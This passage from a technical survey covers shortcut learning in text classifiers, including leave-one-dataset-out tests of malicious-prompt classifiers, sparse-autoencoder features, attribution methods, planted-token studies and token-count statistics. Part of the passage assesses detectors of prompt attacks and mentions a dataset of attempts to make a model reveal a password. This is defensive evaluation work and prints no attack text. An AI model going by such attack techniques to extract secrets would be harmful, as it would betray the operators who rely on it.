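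In other ways, leaving out one dataset is too easy a test. About 10.5% of Fomin's prompts, all benign, were exact duplicates of prompts in another dataset, so copies of the held-out prompts could remain in the training data. Training on a similar dataset can also make up for the missing one. Accuracy on the two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when both were left out.

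### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the classifier had learned from individual datasets, Fomin trained another version on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a small number of active features, which people can try to name. The SAE for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at each token.

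Let w_j be the weight of feature j in the classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight in the classifier trained without dataset i. Fomin defines the feature's coefficient retention as the lowest ratio between the two:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If the retention is near 0, the weight depends on one dataset, and if it is negative, leaving out that dataset reverses the weight's sign. For example, one feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

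Fomin flagged features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. This threshold flagged 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 flags 14% of the 50 features and a threshold of 0.7 flags 56%. The number of features examined also matters. The 0.5 threshold flags 25% of the top 20 and 43% of the top 200.

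A simpler check would look for features that are about as common in benign prompts as in malicious ones. Six of the 14 flagged Llama features were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts, so a check with that cut-off would have missed them. With a cut-off of 2, it would have missed only one.

A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. Six of the flagged features depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password. A feature that responds to requests for passwords would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though such a request is evidence of an attack. High retention doesn't rule out an artefact either, since an artefact common to all the datasets would keep its weight whichever one was missing.

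The measure does flag a token found at only one clinic, such as "NX7", even though no split by source, including leave-one-source-out, can test that token's effect on predictions. In a bag-of-words classifier trained with a penalty, the code's weight would be zero if its clinic were missing from training, so its retention would be zero. The name of a disease that only this clinic treats would also be flagged, so someone would still have to decide which of the two is spurious.

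Fomin tested whether the flagged features cause the gap between the two evaluations by removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier. On the datasets with both labels, the average AUC with one dataset left out went from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry overlapping information, and he does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap. The test doesn't rule out that they do, because 43% of the top 200 is about 86 features, and most of those were still in place.

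### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the classifier work better on a dataset left out of its training. The first six used Llama, for which the AUC gap was 8.4 points. The table shows the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result, in percentage points.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
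| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/n, where n is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Balance the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second fix is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the 16 directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about attacks. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. Some overlap is inevitable in this benchmark because in 11 of the 17 datasets, every example has the same label.

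The same feature of the benchmark probably explains why balancing worked in the hospital notes that Tan and colleagues studied but not here. Giving every source the same label rate requires both positive and negative documents from each source, and reweighting can't create benign prompts in a dataset that has none. None of these methods came close with reasonable tuning, but Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so the results don't rule them out.

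### Test sets from elsewhere

Many researchers test a model on a collection that someone else built, and treat a good score there as evidence that it has not learned artefacts. This only works if the new collection doesn't contain the same artefacts as the training data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes HaluBench, a benchmark for detecting false answers from language models. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from an older benchmark, HaluEval. On those examples, a simple model recovered the labels with an AUC of 0.971 using six surface features, without the question as input. A detector that had learned the artefact from HaluEval would also do well on HaluBench.

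In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how well out-of-distribution test sets reveal known shortcuts in question answering, where a model selects the answer to a question from a passage. They tested ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset for five shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation set into questions the shortcut can solve and questions it can't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

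They then ranked the ten models by average reliance and by score on each of five outside test sets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Test set | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76–0.78 |
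| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

The paper gives two slightly different values for each of the first two test sets. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so the difference between NewsQA and SQuAD's own validation set amounts to about one pair. The low values at the bottom are much harder to dismiss. The highest-scoring model on NaturalQuestions lost an average of 4.65% in accuracy without the shortcuts, while the model that relied on them least lost 3.61%.

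The ordinary validation set ranked the models in this group in roughly the right order because the stronger models both answered more questions correctly and relied less on shortcuts. But the validation score didn't show how much any of them relied on shortcuts. Measuring that required dividing the validation questions by shortcut, which only works for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

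Štefánik and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on each collection. All the models relied on some of the same shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. A shortcut learned from SQuAD can therefore also raise the score on an outside test set. Related evidence had come from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024), in which methods meant to reduce shortcuts improved scores on other collections, but reduced reliance on the shortcuts did not explain the improvement.

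Shared shortcuts can't be the only factor, because TriviaQA was the best of the test sets and one of the worst training sets. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format matters. The two weakest test sets have unusual formatting, such as markers between parts of the passage, and a model's score on them may mostly measure how well it handles that formatting. Format may also matter in security. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared released detectors of malicious instructions and found that their ranking on one benchmark barely predicted their ranking on another. The detectors did best on inputs in the format of their training data.

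Averaging can also hide failures, even when the test set is well chosen. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks on which models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy on new data. They show that this pattern, which researchers often take as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare, can result from averaging over very different examples, with failures concentrated in particular subsets. If "NX7" were rare at the second hospital, the errors it caused would show up only in a separate score for the letters with the code.

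## Why can attributions on validation documents miss the reliance?

A developer who doubts a validation score can look at attributions, which score each token's contribution to a prediction. Attributions showed that the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on headers, but the code "NX7" is far rarer than those headers were. The validation set may not contain the code. Even if it does, averaging can hide the code's score, the score can be split with other tokens, or the person reading the result can think the code is harmless.

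Some of these failures come from the attribution method and others from the choice of documents. Knowing how the main methods calculate their scores helps distinguish the two.

### Four ways to score a token

Suppose a letter contains "NX7", and the code has the weight of 2.35 it got with the weaker penalty. The letter's other words contribute 0.847, so the total score is 3.197 and the predicted probability of disease is 96%.

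For a linear classifier, the simplest attribution is weight times input:

a_j = w_j × x_j

Here x_j is 1 if the letter contains token j and 0 if it doesn't. The code scores 2.35 in this letter and 0 in letters without it.

A neural network has no single weight per token, but the gradient of its output with respect to a token's input vector plays a similar role. Multiplying this gradient by the input vector gives an attribution called gradient times input, which can fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution to x is also zero, even though x raised the output.

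Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ (for text, often vectors of zeros) to the real input x:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

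Shapley values come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them into a method called SHAP. Imagine revealing a letter's n tokens to the classifier one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

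The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, and f(S) is the classifier's expected output given only the tokens in S. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the score if a letter contains "NX7", the clinic's header, or both. Whichever of the two is added first gets 2 and the other gets 0, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 1. For a linear model with independent tokens, the formula simplifies to w_j × (x_j − the average of x_j). The average for "NX7" is 6/8,000, so its Shapley value in the example letter is 2.348.

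LIME fits a simple linear model g to the classifier's predictions f(z) for altered copies z of the document. It minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and Ω(g) limits the number of words in the explanation. Suppose the example letter contains only the code and one symptom word worth 0.847. The predicted probability is 96.1% with both, 91.3% with the code alone, 70.0% with the symptom alone and 50% with neither. If all four copies count equally, LIME gives the code an effect of 34 percentage points and the symptom 12.

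All four methods rank "NX7" first in this letter. A developer who happened to explain this letter would probably see the code at the top of the list.

### Tokens that are not in the document

About a quarter of the time, no validation letter contains "NX7". Its weight times input is then zero in every letter, and LIME can't delete it because it isn't there. Lundberg and Lee make this a formal requirement called missingness, where a feature missing from the input must get an attribution of zero.

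Their formula for linear models seems to break this rule. It gives "NX7" a value of −0.0018 in every letter without the code, because it treats the code's absence as a known fact about the letter and compares it with the average letter. This value is far too small for anyone to notice.

This failure comes from the choice of documents, and developers could compute attributions on the training letters instead. They hold documents out because accuracy on the training set is misleading, but attributions don't measure accuracy. In a linear classifier, the code has a weight of 2.35 whichever letter it appears in, and all six letters that contain it are available, though someone still has to find them among 10,000.

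### Averages that favour common words

Few people read thousands of explanations, so developers usually average them. If one of the 2,000 validation letters contains "NX7", its average attribution is 2.35/2,000, or 0.0012. The word "review" has a weight of 0.08 but appears in 40% of the letters, so its average is 0.032. "Review" therefore ranks far above the code, which would have to appear in 28 letters to overtake it.

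Averaging the absolute SHAP values instead gives 0.0029 for "NX7" and 0.038 for "review". Using the training letters doesn't help either, because the code's average there is only 0.0018.

*Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) points out that, in data such as text, a feature's overall importance depends on how often it occurs as well as on its weight. That measure is reasonable for describing what usually drives the predictions, but it is a poor way to find rare tokens that could cause errors elsewhere.

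LIME's procedure for choosing which explanations to show also favours common words. Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by the square root of its summed attributions, and choose documents that together cover as much of the total score as possible. If the attributions were weight times input, "NX7" would score 1.5 and "review" would score 8. In the paper's toy example, the procedure picks two documents that cover every feature except the least common one.

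A developer could instead rank tokens by their largest attribution, or by their average over only the letters that contain them. Either ranking would put "NX7" near the top, but many names of unusual diseases would rank high for the same reason.

Another option is to plot every attribution as a separate point. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses such plots for medical data, and they reveal features with little importance overall but a large effect on a few individuals. With thousands of tokens, someone still has to choose which ones to plot, and choosing by average would leave the code out again.

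### Credit divided among several tokens

Even attributions on a letter that contains the code may miss the reliance if the clinic's template prints other text alongside it, because the weight is split among the template's tokens. In the earlier example, ten template tokens each had a weight of 0.235 and together added 2.35 to the score. A symptom word with a weight of 0.5 would rank above each of them, although the whole template adds almost five times as much to the score.

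Attribution methods also divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Removing one token at a time can miss the reliance completely, because a classifier that reacts to either the code or the header gives the same output when only one of them is deleted.

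The model's tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, can create the same problem by splitting "NX7" into "N", "X" and "7". Someone reading the attributions might then see a moderately high score for "7" and ignore it. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the developer can add up the scores of the pieces, because the scores of all the tokens sum to the change in the output. But they have to know which pieces belong together, and the same piece may have a different effect as part of a different word.

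### Confident predictions

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so a gradient computed on the predicted probability shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain. For "NX7", this gradient would be 0.59 in a letter with a probability of 50%, but only 0.09 in the example letter, where the code itself helps raise the probability to 96%.

In a linear classifier, this shrinks all the attribution scores in a letter by the same factor, which keeps their order but lowers the letter's contribution to an average. Taking the gradient of the classifier's score instead of its probability avoids this shrinkage. In a neural network, the response to an individual token can also level off, as in the function from Sundararajan and colleagues, so the order within a document can change.

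Completeness causes a different problem. Suppose a model's output rises as a feature increases from its baseline, then falls back to its starting value. The total change is zero, so integrated gradients assigns the feature zero attribution, even though the output may be changing steeply at the actual input.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method such as SHAP or integrated gradients cannot, on its own, do better than random guessing at whether a model is sensitive to a feature. "Linear" means that if the model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

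The theorem is a worst-case result about small changes to continuous inputs, such as a token's vector. It doesn't directly cover whether a token is present or absent. It also doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't affect the scores for "NX7" in the bag-of-words classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what to ask about the model and then querying it many times with changed inputs.

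### Evidence from missing text

A classifier can also rely on a token's absence. Suppose a template prints a header on 90% of negative letters and no positive ones, and the header has a weight of −2. The classifier then treats a letter without the header as more likely to be positive. Weight times input gives the missing header a score of zero, so it doesn't show this reliance in a positive letter. The linear SHAP formula gives the missing header a score of −2 × (0 − 0.45) = 0.9, but the letter contains no header text to highlight.

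This may have happened in the LoRA experiments with planted dates, where the smallest model seemed to treat a missing date as evidence for the other class.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in image classifiers. In its example, a network recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. An attribution computed on a picture of a setter can't reveal this, because the other snout isn't in the picture. The paper suggests also computing the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the snout gets a negative score.

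The clinic could do the equivalent by explaining the positive score of negative letters, where the header would stand out. Choosing different documents therefore solves much of the problem when the artefact is common. Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative score can also be noise, so it isn't proof by itself.

### Altered copies that look like nothing in training

LIME and similar methods depend on the classifier's predictions for documents with words missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that these predictions partly reflect arbitrary details of training. They describe a BERT classifier trained on single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which was not in the training data. The classifier's prediction for that token depends largely on the random seed and the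 initial weights, but every explanation compares the prediction for the original word with it.

Their solution is to add heavily masked copies of the documents to the training data, which lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. They also compared LIME, integrated gradients and other methods with a random search for the most important tokens, giving each the same amount of computation. Only their new search method consistently beat the random search.

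The table separates the failures that better documents would fix from those they wouldn't.

| Failure | Source of the problem | Would explaining the six "NX7" letters fix it? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation letter contains the code | Documents | Yes | None needed |
| The average hides the code | Summary | Only if someone reads the letters separately | Rank by the largest score |
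| Template tokens or word pieces share the credit | Method | No | Score the whole template or code together |
| The response has levelled off | Method | No | Integrated gradients, or the score instead of the probability |
| The classifier relies on a missing header | Both | No | Explain letters from the other class |
| Altered copies are unlike real letters | Method | No | Train on masked copies too |
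| The reader sees the code and ignores it | Reader | No | Ask the clinic what the code means |

### Planted tokens in film reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of the attribution methods in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each collection by 20% with artificial examples whose labels depended only on planted tokens.

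In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the order of two tokens determined it, and neither token alone indicated the label. BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, were then trained on data with these planted tokens. On test sets in which every example had planted tokens, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the tokens scored 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones.

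The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. Bastings and colleagues looked at only the top token in the single-token test and the top two in the pair test. Each cell lists results for SST-2, IMDB and the comments, in that order.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
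| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

Gradient length measures only the size of each token's gradient, so it doesn't show which label the token supports. It was the best method for BERT and often the worst for the LSTM. Its precision on single tokens in the LSTM fell from 1.00 on IMDB to 0.37 on the comments, so a method that works on one task can fail on another even with the same type of model.

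In this table, single-token shortcuts are easy to find with LIME, but not with gradient times input on BERT. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary of this work for Google, describe them as easy to find, which does not hold in every case.

Minor settings also affected the results. The integrated gradients scores for BERT in the table use a mask token as the baseline. With padding as the baseline, precision on single tokens in IMDB dropped from 0.99 to 0.28. LIME improved considerably as the number of altered copies rose from 100 to 1,000, especially on long texts, but little beyond that.

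These results come from a single training run of models that were standard in 2021, so the exact ranking may not hold for newer ones. The test also made the methods' task easier, because the planted examples made up about a sixth of the training data and every test document had planted tokens, which removes the problems of missing documents and averaging. Even so, several popular methods missed tokens that completely determined the prediction.

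Without planted tokens, it is hard to know which attribution method to trust. In one real SST-2 review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, and another gave it the lowest.

### Artefacts the user doesn't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert someone who didn't know what to look for. They worked with X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In one setting, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development. They used stripes and a blurred background in the same way.

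They counted a network as relying on the artefact only if adding it to images from other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the artefact's class. For a network to count as normal, that share could be at most 10%. They then compared attribution maps using a similarity measure on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

When the tag was in the image, the maps did highlight it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from networks that didn't use the tag also had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. In the dog photographs, the basic gradient method even came closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71), so a highlighted code doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it.

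Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for images without the tag and concluded that a user couldn't tell from these maps that one network was defective. However, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods on the hand X-rays, which is weak on their own scale. The maps differed, but the differences didn't point to a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). In half the design, the researchers told people that the classifier might rely on artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

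| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Artefact model, not told | Artefact model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Attribution maps helped somewhat, since people who hadn't been warned about possible artefacts gave the artefact model a median rating of 3 with the maps and 4 without them. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a warning didn't lower it. People rejected the model only when they knew about possible artefacts and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

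Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replacing the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 image networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks and then had to identify which of the other 60 relied on the artefact. Given attribution maps of images without the artefact, it was right 84% to 90% of the time when the image belonged to the artefact's class and 59% to 69% when it belonged to another class, compared with 50% for guessing.

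So explanations can contain evidence of an artefact that isn't in the document, even if people can't see that evidence. This is of limited use to the hospital, which has one classifier and no collection of similar ones with known artefacts. The images also showed simple shapes, which vary much less than clinic letters do.

Neither study tested text. "NX7" may be harder to recognise as an artefact than a tag on an X-ray, because clinic letters are full of meaningful codes and abbreviations.

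### Hospital discharge summaries

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, applied LIME to the kind of document in the clinic example. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median.

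They deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time from each of 20 summaries. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp fall in the model's confidence, and those after the third or fourth made little difference. Readers therefore learn very little from most of a typical top-ten list, and a token that shares its credit with others could easily be among the lower-ranked words that people learn to ignore.

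The 200 top-ranked words from these summaries included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Miok and colleagues regard these as uninformative and show that filtering them out leaves a more sensible-looking list, with medical terms such as "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". The filter is a bad idea for finding artefacts, because formatting marks and odd codes are what a developer should be looking for. A filter that removes tokens containing anything but letters would also remove "NX7".

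The study doesn't establish whether the underscores were noise in LIME or influenced the model. In MIMIC notes, underscores replace names and dates removed for privacy, so their number could plausibly be related to the length of the note and of the hospital stay. Deleting only the underscores and checking whether the predictions change would be a better test than judging the list by how medical it looks.

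Miok and colleagues also made 500 altered copies of an invented note by masking random words. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%), including some that were barely readable, a probability above 75% for a long stay. This fits the argument by Hase and colleagues, but high confidence alone doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because a bag-of-words classifier would also give a high probability to a broken sentence that kept the right words.

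### Explanations on documents from another source

The errors occur on letters from the second hospital, so explaining those letters might seem a better way to find artefacts. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested how well attributions hold up on new kinds of text by training BERT on reviews from one collection and explaining its predictions on others.

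They used two measures. Sufficiency is how well the prediction holds up when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when those tokens are removed. Both often improved on the new text, but so did the scores of a random ranking, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the explanations had become more accurate.

For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness score of DeepLift, a method related to integrated gradients, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The score of a random ranking also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 on all three datasets, so its higher scores don't show that it ranked tokens better. The model's predictions are probably easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, whichever tokens are removed.

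In some cases the lead disappeared. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, the random ranking and gradient times input both scored 0.27, and DeepLift scored 0.25. The best method, which multiplies the model's attention to each token by the corresponding gradient, scored 0.51 and beat the random ranking on every pair of collections.

These measures cover up to half the tokens in a review, so they don't directly test whether one artefact ranks first. They also rely on deleting tokens, which has the problems that Hase and colleagues describe. Still, a developer explaining a classifier's predictions on letters from a new hospital should compare any attribution method with a random ranking before trusting it.

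### Where attributions work well

Attributions have worked much better for artefacts that are common and visible. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare two newsgroup classifiers, one of which relied on headers and names. Each person saw explanations of six posts, and each explanation contained up to six words. People were generally good at picking the classifier that did better on religion web pages.

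In a second experiment, people without machine-learning training read ten explanations at a time and marked words for removal. When the posts were chosen with LIME's procedure, they removed an average of about 200 words over three rounds, and accuracy on the web pages improved. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes.

A third experiment used a deliberately bad image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. After 27 graduate students saw explanations of its predictions, the number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This result is much stronger than the one from Adebayo and colleagues. However, the students had all taken a machine-learning course, and the ten examples included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

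These tasks were easier because the spurious features were common. In a simulated version with product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. The average review contained 1.5 of them, so a handful of explanations would include several. But if only one validation letter in 2,000 contains "NX7", someone who reads 100 random explanations has about a 5% chance of seeing the code.

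A newer approach looks for documents with unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests it on classifiers that combine images with text. When the researchers planted a line beginning "Site:" in the text, the text's share of the attribution rose from 41.2% to 72.9%. By comparing each document with a reference group, the method detected 81% of the planted text shortcuts at one threshold, with false alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets.

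This avoids averaging, so it is better suited to rare artefacts. The artefact still has to be in one of the documents, and at a false alarm rate of 4.4%, a search of 2,000 letters would flag the letter containing "NX7" and about 88 others. A hospital could check 89 letters, but the person checking them would have to know that "NX7" is only a template code.

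## How can suspect tokens be found in the training documents?

All six letters that contain "NX7" are in the hospital's collection, so a search of the labelled letters can find the code even if no validation letter contains it. The simplest search counts how often each token occurs with each label. It works well for common tokens and badly for rare ones, but a record of each letter's clinic helps a great deal.

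### Which correlations are suspicious

Counts must be compared with a baseline, the share of positive documents expected among those containing a harmless token. Gardner and colleagues derive theirs from the strict view that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. If the two labels are equally common, half the documents containing any given token should then be positive.

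They explain departures from this baseline with a simple model of how people collect data. Suppose half the documents containing a token are positive in some ideal pool. A collector draws documents from the pool but rejects a negative one that contains the token with probability r, then draws again. Among the accepted documents with the token, the positive share is

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

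A rejection rate of 7.7% is enough to produce the 52% share for "review", and a rate of 100% produces the 100% share for "NX7". Collecting more documents in the same way makes these departures from 50% easier to detect but doesn't remove them, so more artefacts can be detected in larger datasets.

Real language almost never meets the baseline. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with toy reviews such as "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing". For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the sentiment, half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones would have to use negation. Eisenstein instead proposes asking whether changing a word would change the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not, even if the reviewers prefer pizza, but replacing "delicious" would. Answering that question requires knowledge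 of the subject, which can't be obtained by counting words.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses the same idea as two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that replacing the word in a document with that label would change the correct label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a document with a different label would change the correct label to the first one. A director's name in a film review is low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good classifier has to use it together with other words. "NX7" is also low on both, but a count can't show this, so someone at the hospital has to judge the tokens it flags.

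### What counting can detect

Gardner and colleagues score each token with a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of documents that contain the token, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the baseline share. The statistic measures the departure from the baseline in standard errors. Over all 10,000 clinic letters, the two spurious tokens score

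- "NX7": (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/6) = 2.45
- "review": (0.52 − 0.5) / √(0.25/4,000) = 2.53

The scores are almost equal, although the code's weight in the classifier was about 30 times as large (2.35 against 0.08, with the weaker penalty). The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, and thousands of letters provide good evidence for even a weak correlation.

A score above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level if the hospital were testing only one token. But it has to test every token, and about one in 32 meaningless tokens that occur in six letters would appear in only one class by chance.

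The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the letters contain 20,000 different tokens and the hospital looks for links with either label, the threshold rises to about 4.7. A token whose documents all have one label scores √n, so it needs at least 23 documents to reach the threshold. The formula is only approximate for small counts, and an exact calculation gives 20. (Gardner and colleagues test in one direction only, which would make these figures 21 and 19.)

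| Documents containing the token | Share with one label needed to reach z = 4.7 |
|---|---|
| 6 | Impossible |
| 23 | 100% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 4,000 | 54% |

"NX7" can't reach the threshold however strongly the classifier relies on it. "Review" also falls short, but it does little harm.

The hospital could test fewer tokens. If it tested only 50 codes from the letter headers, it would still need 11 letters with the same label, which is more than six. It could also rank tokens by the share alone. Pointwise mutual information, a common measure, does roughly this by comparing a label's frequency among documents containing the token with the label's overall frequency. "NX7" would then rank at the top, but so would every token that appears in only one letter. Researchers usually exclude such rare tokens by setting a minimum frequency, which removes "NX7" as well.

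The test also assumes that each occurrence is independent evidence. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, even within one example. If a template printed "NX7" four times per letter, the code would have 24 appearances and a score of 4.9, enough to flag it even though the repeats add no new evidence. Duplicate documents inflate scores in the same way.

Counting is much more useful for common words. Gardner and colleagues used it to test 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, at a corrected 1% significance level. They found many more suspect words than a ranking by mutual information would suggest. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" for entailment (the second sentence follows from the first).

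The scores were also somewhat related to what a model learned. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each label with the 50 lowest. The average predicted probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. On RTE, a collection about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Single words are unnatural inputs, and the experiment provides no evidence about rare tokens because every word tested appeared at least 20 times.

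Many weak correlations can add up. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, kept only the stop words in each text, such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them. A simple score based on how often each stop word occurred in each class was right for 64.3% of IMDB film reviews and 70.4% of Yelp reviews, against 50% for guessing. BERT, trained on the same shuffled words, reached 68.7% and 77.3%. Some of this accuracy may come from real evidence, because standard lists of stop words include "no" and "not".

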